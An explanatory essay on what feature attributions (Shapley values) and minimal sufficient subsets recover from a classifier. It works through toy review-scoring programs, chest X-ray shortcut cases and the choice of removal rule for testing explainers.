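# What feature attributions and minimal sufficient subsets are meant to recover from a neural network, and how to test whether they do

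## What an explanation of a single prediction claims

A classifier is a function that takes an input made of many features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table, and returns a score for each category. The category with the highest score is the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind explanation methods, reduces this to f(x), where x is a list of numbers and f(x) is a single number, usually the score of one category. The survey places no condition on f, which may be a neural network, whose millions of internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) are set by training on labelled examples, or a few lines of handwritten code.

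The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* calls an explanation post-hoc when it is computed after training. It also separates local methods, which deal with individual predictions, from global methods, which deal with whole datasets. In the local case, a person has a finished model, one input and one prediction, and wants to know which features mattered. The finished network or program is the explained model, and the explainer is the method that takes this model and the input and returns an answer.

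### Scores and subsets

Explainers produce explanations in two forms. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy model small enough to work out both by hand. The model scores how positive a film review is. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the output is 0.7.

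One kind of explainer returns a feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for one prediction. In this review, "nice" gets 0.4, "good" gets 0.3 and every other word gets 0. The scores here are Shapley values. Each is the amount a word adds to the output, averaged over all the orders in which the words can be added, and the scores sum to the output, 0.7. The other kind of explainer returns a minimal sufficient subset, a set of features that is enough for the prediction but would not be if any feature were removed. For this review the subset is {"nice"}, because the program returns 0.7 on that word alone.

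The attribution gives "good" almost as much credit as "nice", while the subset leaves "good" out. Both results are correct. The attribution gives "good" 0.3 because, without "nice", the program would have used "good" instead and returned 0.6. But when "nice" is present, deleting "good" changes nothing. We already know everything about the program, so whether "good" mattered depends on what the person asking means by "mattered".

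An explainer's target is the quantity or set it would return if it made no estimation error. An explainer can fail by missing its target, or by hitting a target that doesn't answer the user's question. Users confuse these two failures when they take the few features with the highest scores and treat them as a minimal sufficient subset. In the film review, "nice" and "good" have the two highest scores, but they are not a minimal sufficient subset.

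Most explainers belong to one of a handful of families:

- Gradient methods measure how fast the output would change under a tiny change to each feature. Class activation maps, a relative used on images, draw a coarse heat map from the activity in a network's late layers.
- Removal methods take out a feature, or a patch of features, and record how far the output moves.
- Local linear fits, of which LIME is the best known, blank out random parts of the input many times over and fit a simple weighted sum to the outputs.
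- Shapley methods such as SHAP treat the features as players in a game and divide the output among them.
- Subset search looks for a small group of features that keeps the prediction unchanged when the rest are gone.

These methods can give very different results for the same prediction. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied four of them to one film review and one text classifier built on the language model BERT. The word "eastwood" got the highest score from one gradient method, a middling score from another, and the lowest from a third gradient method and LIME. A developer who suspected that the classifier had learned to associate certain names with good reviews could have found evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method. Such disagreement seems to be general. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks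 in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

As the film review shows, methods can disagree without any of them being broken. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that each method computes some mathematical property of the model, which people then interpret as "importance". That interpretation needs a justification even if the computation is correct.

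### Right answers for odd reasons

With the film program, anyone can check an explanation against the code. Anyone can also inspect every weight in a large network, but nobody can tell from the weights that a given prediction depended on a given patch of the image. High accuracy doesn't show what a prediction depended on either, because a network can reach the right answer in a way that has little to do with the task.

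Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical X-ray classifier that learns to detect cancer in images from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of its images. Because far more of its patients have cancer, the timestamp strongly predicts the correct label, and a network could score very well by using the timestamp and ignoring the body. Such a feature is a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data, but there is no reason to expect it to do so elsewhere.

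The example is invented, but *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports something close to it in real chest X-rays. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

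A drop like that could have several causes, so the team ran a controlled experiment. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score on new images from those hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. This is good evidence that the network was using the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia.

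It is much weaker evidence about which pixels carried that information. A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, got 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images right. Some of its success came from a metal token, similar to the timestamp, that technicians place in the corner of the picture. But most regions of the image were each enough to identify the hospital, so a heat map that marked only the token would have missed much of the identifying information. Zech and colleagues note that their pneumonia network had 6,963,081 parameters and that the available methods for finding out what drove its predictions, including heat maps, were inexact.

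Text classifiers also learn shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues cite work on film-review classifiers that rely mostly on a phrase like "7 / 10" when a review contains one. Newer medical models may use shortcuts too. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained on both X-rays and medical text. They tested whether its predictions of collapsed lungs rely on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Overall AUC was 0.839. Confidence in the late layers was higher for images with a drain, even among patients without a collapsed lung, which is consistent with a shortcut. This evidence is suggestive at best, because AUC was only slightly higher with drains than without (0.840 against 0.812), and three of the five images that the team inspected by eye had a wrong drain label.

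To judge whether an explanation is right, a tester needs to know which features the network used, but a tester who knew that would have little need for the explainer. Zhou and colleagues conclude that direct evaluation on natural data is impossible, because the correlations people hope to discover are by definition the ones they don't yet know about. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on class activation maps, goes further and calls the correct explanation "fundamentally ill-defined" on real data, since it depends on the internal logic of the particular network.

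Explaining a single prediction raises two problems. The first is that we usually don't know what the network's output depends on, though this is a fact about the network. The second is that even given all such facts, the correct explanation is undefined until someone chooses what the explanation should recover. The film program has only the second problem, while a hospital's X-ray network has both.

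### What the model uses and what people expect

A model relies on a feature if its output depends on that feature, whether or not the dependence is sensible. Reliance is easy to confuse with label relevance, the statistical association between a feature and the correct label. In the two-hospital data, the timestamp is relevant to the label no matter which network is trained. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, a network might use only medical signs, as a doctor would, and then an attribution that highlights the timestamp is wrong. A network can also rely on a feature that is irrelevant to the label, such as a white border added to images at random.

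Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, draw the same distinction between explanations that are correct about the process that generated the data and explanations that are correct about the model's behaviour. They adopt the second notion, even where the model has learned something spurious. The distinction matters when testing explainers on artificial data, because knowing how the labels were generated establishes label relevance, but establishing reliance takes a further argument.

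A similar distinction applies to judging explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation made of features is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model relies on. Suppose the X-ray network relies on the timestamp in the top-left corner. A heat map highlighting a shadow on the lung would look right to a radiologist but be unfaithful, while one highlighting the timestamp would be faithful but look like a malfunction. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation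 may be the worst case, because the judge acts on it.

Asking people whether the highlighted features make sense is a poor test of an explainer, because they compare the explanation with their own idea of how to do the task, and that idea contains no information about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg add that if people understood the model well enough to judge, nobody would need the explanation. They make the same objection to scoring explanations against features that human annotators picked out in advance.

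Such a test is also biased against explainers that expose shortcuts, which is a large part of what people want explainers for. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) describes an evaluation of explainers on networks that predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. The evaluators assumed that the network must have relied on the noun it took for the subject. If a network had in fact used some other cue, an explainer that found the cue would lose marks, and an explainer that pointed to the noun regardless would gain them.

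An explanation can help people make better decisions without describing how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. Yet every explanation would be false, because the highlighted text would have nothing to do with what produced the prediction.

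People can still take part in a test. In one design, they see some explanations and then try to predict the model's output on new inputs. Their guesses are compared with the model's behaviour rather than with their own sense of what is reasonable. Camburu and colleagues (2019) call this a good but expensive proxy for how people use explanations in practice.

Researchers still have no agreed measure of faithfulness. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for the quality of explanations. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions and reach conclusions that vary with the task and the model.

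### The order of work

Anyone choosing or judging an explainer for the X-ray network has to make several decisions before computing any score, and each depends on the one before it. The first is which question to ask: whether the prediction would have been different without the timestamp, whether the timestamp would have been enough by itself, or how much credit it should get relative to the lungs. The answers can differ for the same image.

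All of these questions involve removing features, so the next decision is the removal rule, which specifies what replaces a removed feature. The network only accepts full images, so a removed corner has to be filled with something. We can fill it from a baseline, a reference input that stands for missing information, such as an all-black image, or paste in the same corner from other patients' X-rays. If no training image had a black corner, filling it with black creates an off-distribution input, one unlike anything the network was trained on, and the output may change as much because of the black patch as because of the missing timestamp.

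Once the question and the removal rule are fixed, one can work out the explainer's target and check whether it answers the question. If it does, the explainer still needs to be tested on a model with known reliance, meaning that someone has established what the model relies on by construction, training, architecture or intervention, without using the explainer under test. The film program qualifies because its author wrote every rule. Zhou and colleagues establish reliance through training. They change the labels so that the original features no longer predict them well, add a watermark that does, and infer from high accuracy that the network must be using the watermark.

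Scoring then compares the explanation with the known reliance. A bad score may mean that the explainer estimates its target poorly, or that the test was built for a different target. For example, a test built around minimal sufficient subsets penalizes a Shapley explainer for giving "good" its Shapley value of 0.3. A good score is not conclusive either. Camburu and colleagues' 2019 test uses a network that selects its own input words, and they describe the test as necessary but not sufficient because they can guarantee only part of what that network does.

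## Choosing the question the explanation should answer

Camburu and colleagues' film-review program looks for "very good", then "nice", then "good", so only the words "very", "good" and "nice" can affect its output. We can list what it returns when any combination of these words is removed.

| Words left in the review | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 0.6 |
| nice | 0.7 |
| very, good | 0.9 |
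| very, nice | 0.7 |
| good, nice | 0.7 |
| very, good, nice | 0.9 |

The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" has no "very", so only four of these rows apply. A word's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the output over the two orders in which "good" and "nice" can be added to an empty review. If "good" goes in first, it raises the output from 0 to 0.6, and "nice" then adds 0.1. If "nice" goes in first, it adds 0.7 and "good" adds nothing. The Shapley values are therefore (0.1 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.4 for "nice" and (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3 for "good". The minimal sufficient subset contains only "nice".

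The gap is wider for a second review, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", where the output is 0.9. Three words can be inserted in six orders, and each row below shows how much each word adds to the output when it is inserted.

| Order of adding | very | good | nice |
|---|---|---|---|
| very, good, nice | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| very, nice, good | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| good, very, nice | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
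| good, nice, very | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| nice, very, good | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| nice, good, very | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.117 | 0.417 | 0.367 |

The minimal sufficient subset is {"very", "good"}, since the program returns 0.9 only when both words are present. "Nice" is not in the subset, even though its Shapley value is about three times that of "very". The program returns only 0.7 for "good" and "nice" together, the two words with the highest Shapley values.

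### Average effect, or enough as it stands

A Shapley value measures how much a word adds, on average, over partial versions of the review. A minimal sufficient subset is a set of words that is just enough for the model's output in the review as it stands. Camburu and colleagues (2019) describe this as the difference between an average over a neighbourhood of the input and the features used on the input in isolation.

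The two questions have different answers for "nice" in the second review. The program never reaches its check for "nice" on that review. But in three of the four rows of the first table that contain "nice", the program returns 0.7 because of that word, so an average over partial versions has to give it credit.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they were designed to divide a team's winnings fairly. A player who could have won money in a smaller team has a claim to a share, even if the full team would have won just as much without them. Whether a word in a film review should get credit for the same reason depends on what the person asking wants to know.

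### What each answer leaves out

Shapley values don't show whether a feature is redundant. A program that adds 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" has the same output and Shapley values on the first review as the film program. But its minimal subset is {"nice", "good"} because it needs both words, while the film program's is {"nice"} because it needs only that one. Minimal subsets don't show whether a program would use a feature outside the subset as a backup. The film program would use "good" if "nice" were missing, but a program that ignored "good" completely would also have the subset {"nice"}.

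Camburu and colleagues show further gaps with three programs that score beer reviews. Each sentiment word has a fixed value: 1 for "amazing", 0.6 for "good" and "refreshing", −0.3 for "peculiar", −0.6 for "bad" and −1 for "horrible". The programs attach each sentiment word to the nearest aspect word ("taste", "smell", "appearance" or a variation such as "tastes"). If several sentiment words attach to one aspect, the program uses the strongest value when they all have the same sign and adds the values up otherwise. One program returns the score for taste, another the score for smell, and the third the sum over all aspects, with every score limited to the range from −1 to 1. Removing a word leaves a blank with no meaning in its place.

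The taste program returns 0.6 for "Tastes good, refreshing". Either sentiment word is enough for that output if "Tastes" is present, so the minimal sufficient subsets are {"Tastes", "good"} and {"Tastes", "refreshing"}. An explainer that returns only one of them doesn't show that the other is also sufficient. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 each for "good" and "refreshing". They correctly treat the two sentiment words alike, but they don't show whether the program needs both or just either one.

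Features can also cancel each other out. The third program gives "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste" an overall score of 1 because the good smell (0.6) offsets the bad taste (−0.6). The subset {"amazing", "appearance"} is enough for a score of 1, so a minimal subset omits both the smell and the taste, although the program used them. Their Shapley values are not zero. The rules imply values of 0.63 for "amazing", 0.33 for "good", −0.30 for "bad", 0.15 each for "smell" and "appearance", and 0.03 for "taste". (The paper prints somewhat different values, such as 0.52 for "amazing", which don't follow from its rules.) But these values make "taste" look almost irrelevant, even though the program treats all three aspects the same way.

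Sometimes an attribution is an artifact of removing words. On "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", the smell program returns −0.3, which is the value of "peculiar". Yet "Tastes" gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar". When "Tastes" is blanked out, "smell" becomes the nearest aspect to "horrible", and the smell score drops to −1. "Tastes" therefore gets credit for keeping "horrible" from being applied to the smell, which could happen only in versions of the review with words removed. If we change "horrible" to "amazing", the program still returns −0.3 for the smell, but the Shapley value of "Tastes" goes from 0.26 to −0.33. Here too the paper's printed values differ from what its rules imply, and the distortion is worse with the corrected values.

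Subsets have the same problem. On "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the taste program returns 1 by its rules, though the paper prints 0.6. One minimal subset is "Tastes" and the first "amazing", which is reasonable. Another is "Tastes" and the second "amazing", which describes the smell in the full review and attaches to the taste only after "smell" is blanked out. The Shapley values are the better guide here, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

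### What would have to change

People who ask why a model made a prediction often want to know which features, if changed, would have changed the prediction. This is a question about necessity. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) uses the idea of a but-for cause, a feature whose value we can change on its own and thereby change the prediction. An altered input that gets a different prediction is a counterfactual example, and some explainers search for counterfactuals that differ from the original as little as possible.

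In "Tastes good, refreshing", only "Tastes" is necessary for the score. Removing either "good" or "refreshing" alone doesn't change the score, because the other word remains. So "good" belongs to a minimal sufficient subset and has a positive Shapley value, even though it isn't necessary.

The answer also depends on how much the output must change for a feature to count as necessary. In the first film review, deleting "nice" lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.6. Camburu and colleagues count a difference of 0.1 as significant, so for them "nice" is necessary. For a user who cares only whether the score is positive, no single word in that review is necessary. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses a stricter definition: a set of features is necessary if removing it brings the output close to what the model returns, on average, with no information. By that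 definition, the smallest necessary set in both reviews is {"good", "nice"}, even though the second review's output came from "very good", because the program returns 0 only when both words are gone.

Attribution scores can be a poor guide to necessity even for simple models. A poster by Mothilal and colleagues describes a model that returns 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, where neither feature can exceed 1. Since x₁ alone contributes at most 0.45, an output of 1 needs both features. SHAP gave x₁ and x₂ scores of 0.69 and 0.28, and LIME gave 0.34 and 0.07, reflecting the difference in the features' weights. Two counterfactual methods gave nearly equal scores, 0.98 and 0.97 for one and 1.00 and 0.98 for the other, because losing either feature can flip the prediction.

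Mothilal and colleagues then tested top-ranked features on models for three datasets about income and credit. They measured necessity by searching for counterfactuals in which only the feature in question could change, and sufficiency by holding that feature fixed and letting everything else change. The features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On two of the datasets, a search that held the top three features fixed found more counterfactuals than a search restricted to any of them. That comparison is a bit uneven, because the first search had more features to change. The result shows that a user who reads "top-ranked" as "decisive" will often be mistaken, but not that LIME or SHAP computed anything wrongly.

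The same team also studied a model that uses over 200 features to predict whether a hospital will admit a patient. DiCE, a counterfactual explainer, ranked the features recorded at triage highest. LIME ranked the patient's main complaint highest, and SHAP ranked demographic features highest. A hospital worried about discrimination could be reassured or alarmed depending on which explainer it used.

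### When the answers agree

For "The movie was good", the Shapley explanation gives "good" the full 0.6, the minimal sufficient subset is {"good"}, and "good" is the only necessary word. When a single feature is decisive, all three questions identify that feature.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, work out more generally when necessity and sufficiency coincide. They study classifiers that are logical formulas over yes-or-no features. They call a minimal set of an input's characteristics a sufficient reason if it guarantees the decision whatever the values of the other features. In one example, a college admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of a high grade average, work experience or a previous application. Susan passed the exam and has high grades, but has no work experience and is applying for the first time. Her only sufficient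 reason is the exam and the grades, and both are necessary. Greg passed the exam, has work experience and has applied before, but his grades are low. He has two sufficient reasons, the exam with the work experience and the exam with the previous application. Only the exam is necessary, because he would still be admitted if he lacked just one of the other two.

Darwiche and Hirth call a characteristic necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason, and prove that changing any one such characteristic changes the decision. When a decision has only one sufficient reason, every characteristic in it is therefore necessary, and they reserve the word "because" for this case. Susan, for example, got in because of her exam and her grades. The decision on Greg has more than one sufficient reason, so they would not use "because" with any one of them.

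This relationship depends on their demanding notion of "enough". In the beer review, {"amazing", "appearance"} is enough for a score of 1 when everything else is blank, but if we put "bad taste" back, the score falls to 0.4. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* calls a set super-sufficient if it remains sufficient whichever other features of the input we add to it, which this subset does not. Without that property, a necessary feature can be missing from every minimal subset. Deleting "good" from the full beer review lowers the score from 1 to 0.4, so "good" is necessary, but the minimal subsets all consist of "amazing" and one aspect word.

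Even when an input has only one minimal sufficient subset, Shapley values can give credit to features outside it. The second film review's only such subset is {"very", "good"}, but "nice" still gets a Shapley value of 0.367. The Shapley explanation singles out the same words as the subset only if the other words add nothing to any partial version of the review. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that, under certain restrictions on the counterfactuals, a Shapley-based attribution is equivalent to scoring features by how often they appear in the counterfactuals.

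Camburu and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the difference in targets because easy cases are common. They point to the two papers that introduced the subset explainers L2X and INVASE. Both papers compared their explainer with Shapley methods on artificial datasets where the two kinds of explanation happen to pick out the same features. This made the comparisons fair, but neither paper mentioned the overlap. A reader could easily conclude that all the explainers had the same target and that some were better at finding it.

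### Matching the question to the purpose

Suppose a hospital wants to find out whether its X-ray network uses a shortcut, but doesn't know what the shortcut might be. If the network can use either the timestamp or the lungs, as the film program can use either "nice" or "good", an explainer that returns one minimal subset may return only the lungs. Removing only the timestamp won't change the prediction, because the network can still use the lungs. Shapley values are more likely to expose the timestamp, because they average over partial versions of the image, including some where the lungs are missing. This makes them a sensible way to look for possible shortcuts.

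Once we suspect that the model relies on the timestamp, we can use sufficiency as a sharper test by keeping the timestamp, removing everything else and checking whether the prediction stays the same. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, shows why the subset should be minimal by imagining a model that has learned to treat the word "bottle" as a sign of a positive review. If an explanation contains "bottle" along with some positive words, a reader will probably assume that the positive words led to the prediction. The reader can't make that mistake if the minimal subset contains only "bottle".

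A feature with a low Shapley value can still matter. In "Tastes amazing, peculiar smell", the word "smell" gets only 0.02 because its positive and negative effects in different partial versions of the sentence nearly cancel. Yet without that word, the smell program would return 0 instead of −0.3.

The claim that a model doesn't use a protected attribute, such as an applicant's background, can be about one decision or about the whole classifier. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features would change it, which is a question about necessity for one person. They call a classifier biased if it makes a biased decision about anyone. In their example, a second college also accepts a rich hometown in place of high grades, work experience or an earlier application. Susan comes from a rich hometown, but her grades would have got her in anyway, so her admission is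 unbiased. The classifier is still biased, because someone with the same exam result but none of those other qualifications gets in only if their hometown is rich.

Susan's sufficient reasons show this. One is the exam with the grades, and the other is the exam with the hometown. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) states that if some but not all of a decision's sufficient reasons contain a protected feature, the decision is unbiased but the classifier must be biased on some other input. If all of them do, the decision itself is biased. An auditor therefore needs all the sufficient reasons, because the exam and the grades alone would not reveal the classifier's bias. Even the full set for one applicant can't prove that a classifier is unbiased, since the hometown might matter for an applicant nobody has looked at.

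A minimal sufficient subset is usually the natural choice for justifying a single decision to the person it affects, because it consists of facts that were enough for that decision. The college could tell Greg that his exam result and work experience were enough to admit him, which is true and easy to check, although he also had a second sufficient reason. A rejected applicant is more likely to want to know what to change, so the college should offer them a counterfactual.

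Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, call necessity and sufficiency "the building blocks of all successful explanations". That seems too strong for the hospital looking for an unknown shortcut, because a feature may be neither necessary nor part of the subset that an explainer happens to return. Camburu and colleagues suggest using Shapley values and minimal subsets together. For the first film review, using both shows that "nice" was enough and that "good" was redundant but still matters to the program in general. They also argue that doing so reveals the cancellation in the overall beer review. I think "suggests" would be safer, as scores of 0.33 for "good" and −0.30 for "bad" are consistent with a near cancellation but don't establish one.

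### Is one of the answers more natural?

Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue for Shapley values over other attributions in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. They prove that Shapley values are the only attributions that add up to the output (relative to a base value), give absent features zero, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. They also claim that Shapley values agree better with human intuition.

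The theorem covers only attributions whose scores add up. It doesn't cover minimal sufficient subsets, so it gives no reason to prefer an attribution to one of them. The evidence about intuition has a similar limit. In Camburu and colleagues' account, participants heard a story about three people who earn money according to the highest score any of them achieves. The scores were 5, 4 and 0, and all participants divided the credit as 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. The person who scored 4 gets 2 because they would have earned 4 without the top scorer, much as "good" gets credit in the first film review.

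But participants who had to divide credit couldn't answer with a subset, and Lundberg and Lee compared their answers only with SHAP and two other attribution methods. A story about sharing money also prompts people to think about fairness, which Shapley values are designed to capture. If participants had been asked whose score was enough to earn the 5, the obvious answer would have been the top scorer alone. The study provides some evidence that Shapley values match how people divide credit, but almost no evidence that people want credit divided when they ask why a model made a prediction.

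Camburu and colleagues conclude that users should choose the kind of explanation, since different uses call for different ones, and that anyone who publishes an explainer should state its target. They add that the inventors of integrated gradients, a rival attribution method, had already called the preference between their own scores and Shapley values subjective. I agree that users should choose, but the choice is subjective only until the user has a purpose. An auditor who needs to know whether a hometown could ever change a decision needs more than one minimal subset, whatever kind of explanation they prefer.

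## Deciding what it means to remove a feature

Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets both depend on what a model would return if some features were missing. The film program accepts a review of any length, but the X-ray network accepts only full images, so it has no output for an image without the timestamp until someone chooses a rule for removing it.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes feature removal using a second function, usually written v(S), which stands for the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. v(S) must equal the model's actual output when S contains every feature, and it must not depend on the values of features that S leaves out. Many functions meet these two conditions, and the removal rule determines which one is used. Shapley values and sufficient sets are both undefined until v is chosen, because a Shapley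 value is an average of differences between values of v, and a set S is sufficient if v(S) is close enough to the full output.

Covert and colleagues fit 26 explainers into this scheme. The explainers differ in how they remove features, which output they track and how they summarise the results, and these three choices can be combined freely. Two explainers that return Shapley values can therefore have different targets. Even SHAP can have different targets, because Lundberg and Lee defined it with one removal rule and then approximated that rule with another that is easier to compute. Their uniqueness theorem holds for a given v, so it provides no reason to prefer either rule.

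### Four removal rules

Let f be the model, x the input, and R the features outside S.

| Rule | v(S) | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | f(x_S, b_R) | Fill R with values from one baseline b |
| Interventional | E[f(x_S, X_R)] | Fill R from randomly chosen data, whatever the values in S, and average the outputs |
| Conditional | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | Fill R only with values that occur together with the values in S, and average |
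| Deletion or retraining | f_S(x_S) | Use a model that needs only the features in S |

A fixed baseline removes the timestamp by painting the corner black. The interventional rule pastes in corners from randomly chosen X-rays. The conditional rule uses only corners that plausibly go with the lungs in the image, so if the lungs show a tumour, most of the corners will have the cancer centre's timestamp. Retraining fits a new network to images without corners.

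Each rule has variants. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares drawing all the removed features from one row of data with drawing each feature separately. Its example is a model that returns x₁ times x₂, on data where the features are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. With no features known, the average output is 0.5 if we draw whole rows but 0.25 if we draw the features separately. The scores add up to the output minus this average, so on the input (1, 1), where the output is 1, they total 0.5 with whole rows and 0.75 with separate draws.

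Removing features by retraining requires a separate model for each subset of features, which means 1,024 models for ten features. Only one of these is the model we want to explain, so the result describes the training procedure at least as much as the model in use.

### A feature that the model ignores

The rule for removing features can decide whether an unused feature gets credit. Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two features are equal in all the data. Both average zero, and we want to explain the model's output of 1 on the input (1, 1).

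| Known features | Baseline (0, 0) | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rules disagree only when x₂ is known and x₁ is not. The interventional rule draws x₁ at random from the data, so the average output is 0. The conditional rule draws x₁ only from data in which x₂ is 1, where x₁ is also 1, so the output is 1.

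Under the interventional rule, x₁ adds 1 in both orders and x₂ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). Under the conditional rule, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, which gives (0.5, 0.5). Retraining would also give (0.5, 0.5) if the correct label is x₁, because a model trained on x₂ alone would learn to return x₂.

The choice of rule also changes the minimal sufficient subsets. Under the interventional rule, {x₁} is the only one, but under the conditional rule {x₂} is one as well, even though the model never uses x₂.

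*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through a version in which either both features are 0 or both are 1, with equal probability. The output on (1, 1) is 0.5 above average. The conditional rule attributes half of this difference, 0.25, to the unused feature, while the interventional rule attributes none of it to that feature.

### True to the model or true to the data

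Janzing and colleagues think the interventional rule is right and the conditional rule is a mistake. They distinguish a feature in the world from the number entered into the program. Age and blood pressure may be linked in patients, but typing a different age into a form doesn't change the blood pressure entry. The inputs cause the output, so to find the effect of one input we should set it and leave the distribution of the others alone. This argument needs no assumptions about what causes what in patients. By this argument, SHAP's practical shortcut is the correct procedure, and Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop people from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional rule.

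Sundararajan and Najmi also warn that an auditor who requires a model to ignore a protected feature could see a large conditional score for that feature and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. They trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten measurements, but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven, while Shapley values with a fixed baseline gave them zero.

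Some of the problems in the diabetes study come from estimation. Sundararajan and Najmi computed the conditional rule by looking for patients who matched on the known features. If no other patient has exactly the same blood pressure, the only match is the patient in question. When this is true of every feature, all ten get identical scores whatever the model does. Counting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be. Better estimates would fix this problem, but unused features would still get credit because the conditional target itself assigns it to them.

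The case for the conditional rule is that knowing one feature can give us information about another. In the duplicate example, anyone who knows that x₂ is 1, and that the features are always equal, should expect an output of 1. The interventional rule returns 0 because it ignores the information x₂ gives about x₁. Covert and colleagues argue that only the conditional rule is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and that it lets us read explanations as measures of the information each feature carries. The conditional rule also avoids absurd combinations of feature values. *Shapley values*, a set of lecture slides (Covert and Lee, 2022), gives the example of a table row that combines "male" with "housewife".

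The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether removing a feature means overwriting an input or withholding information. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice should depend on the application, and they tested this on two applications.

The first was a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But the model was linear in the log odds of default, and for a linear model a feature's interventional Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average. Moving the feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly that amount, so the interventional ranking was bound to lower the predicted risk fastest. The experiment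 illustrates what interventional values measure, but it isn't independent evidence that applicants would find them more useful.

The second application was a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to drugs. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements and simulated a drug response from 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. A different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with interventional values. Fitting that model took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

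The gene search is about label relevance, and the loan question is about reliance. The interventional rule, or a fixed baseline, is therefore better for finding out what a network uses. If the X-ray network used only the lungs, the conditional rule could still give credit to the timestamp, because the timestamp helps predict how the lungs look. An explainer that gave the timestamp credit would fail a test of reliance, even if it computed the conditional attributions perfectly.

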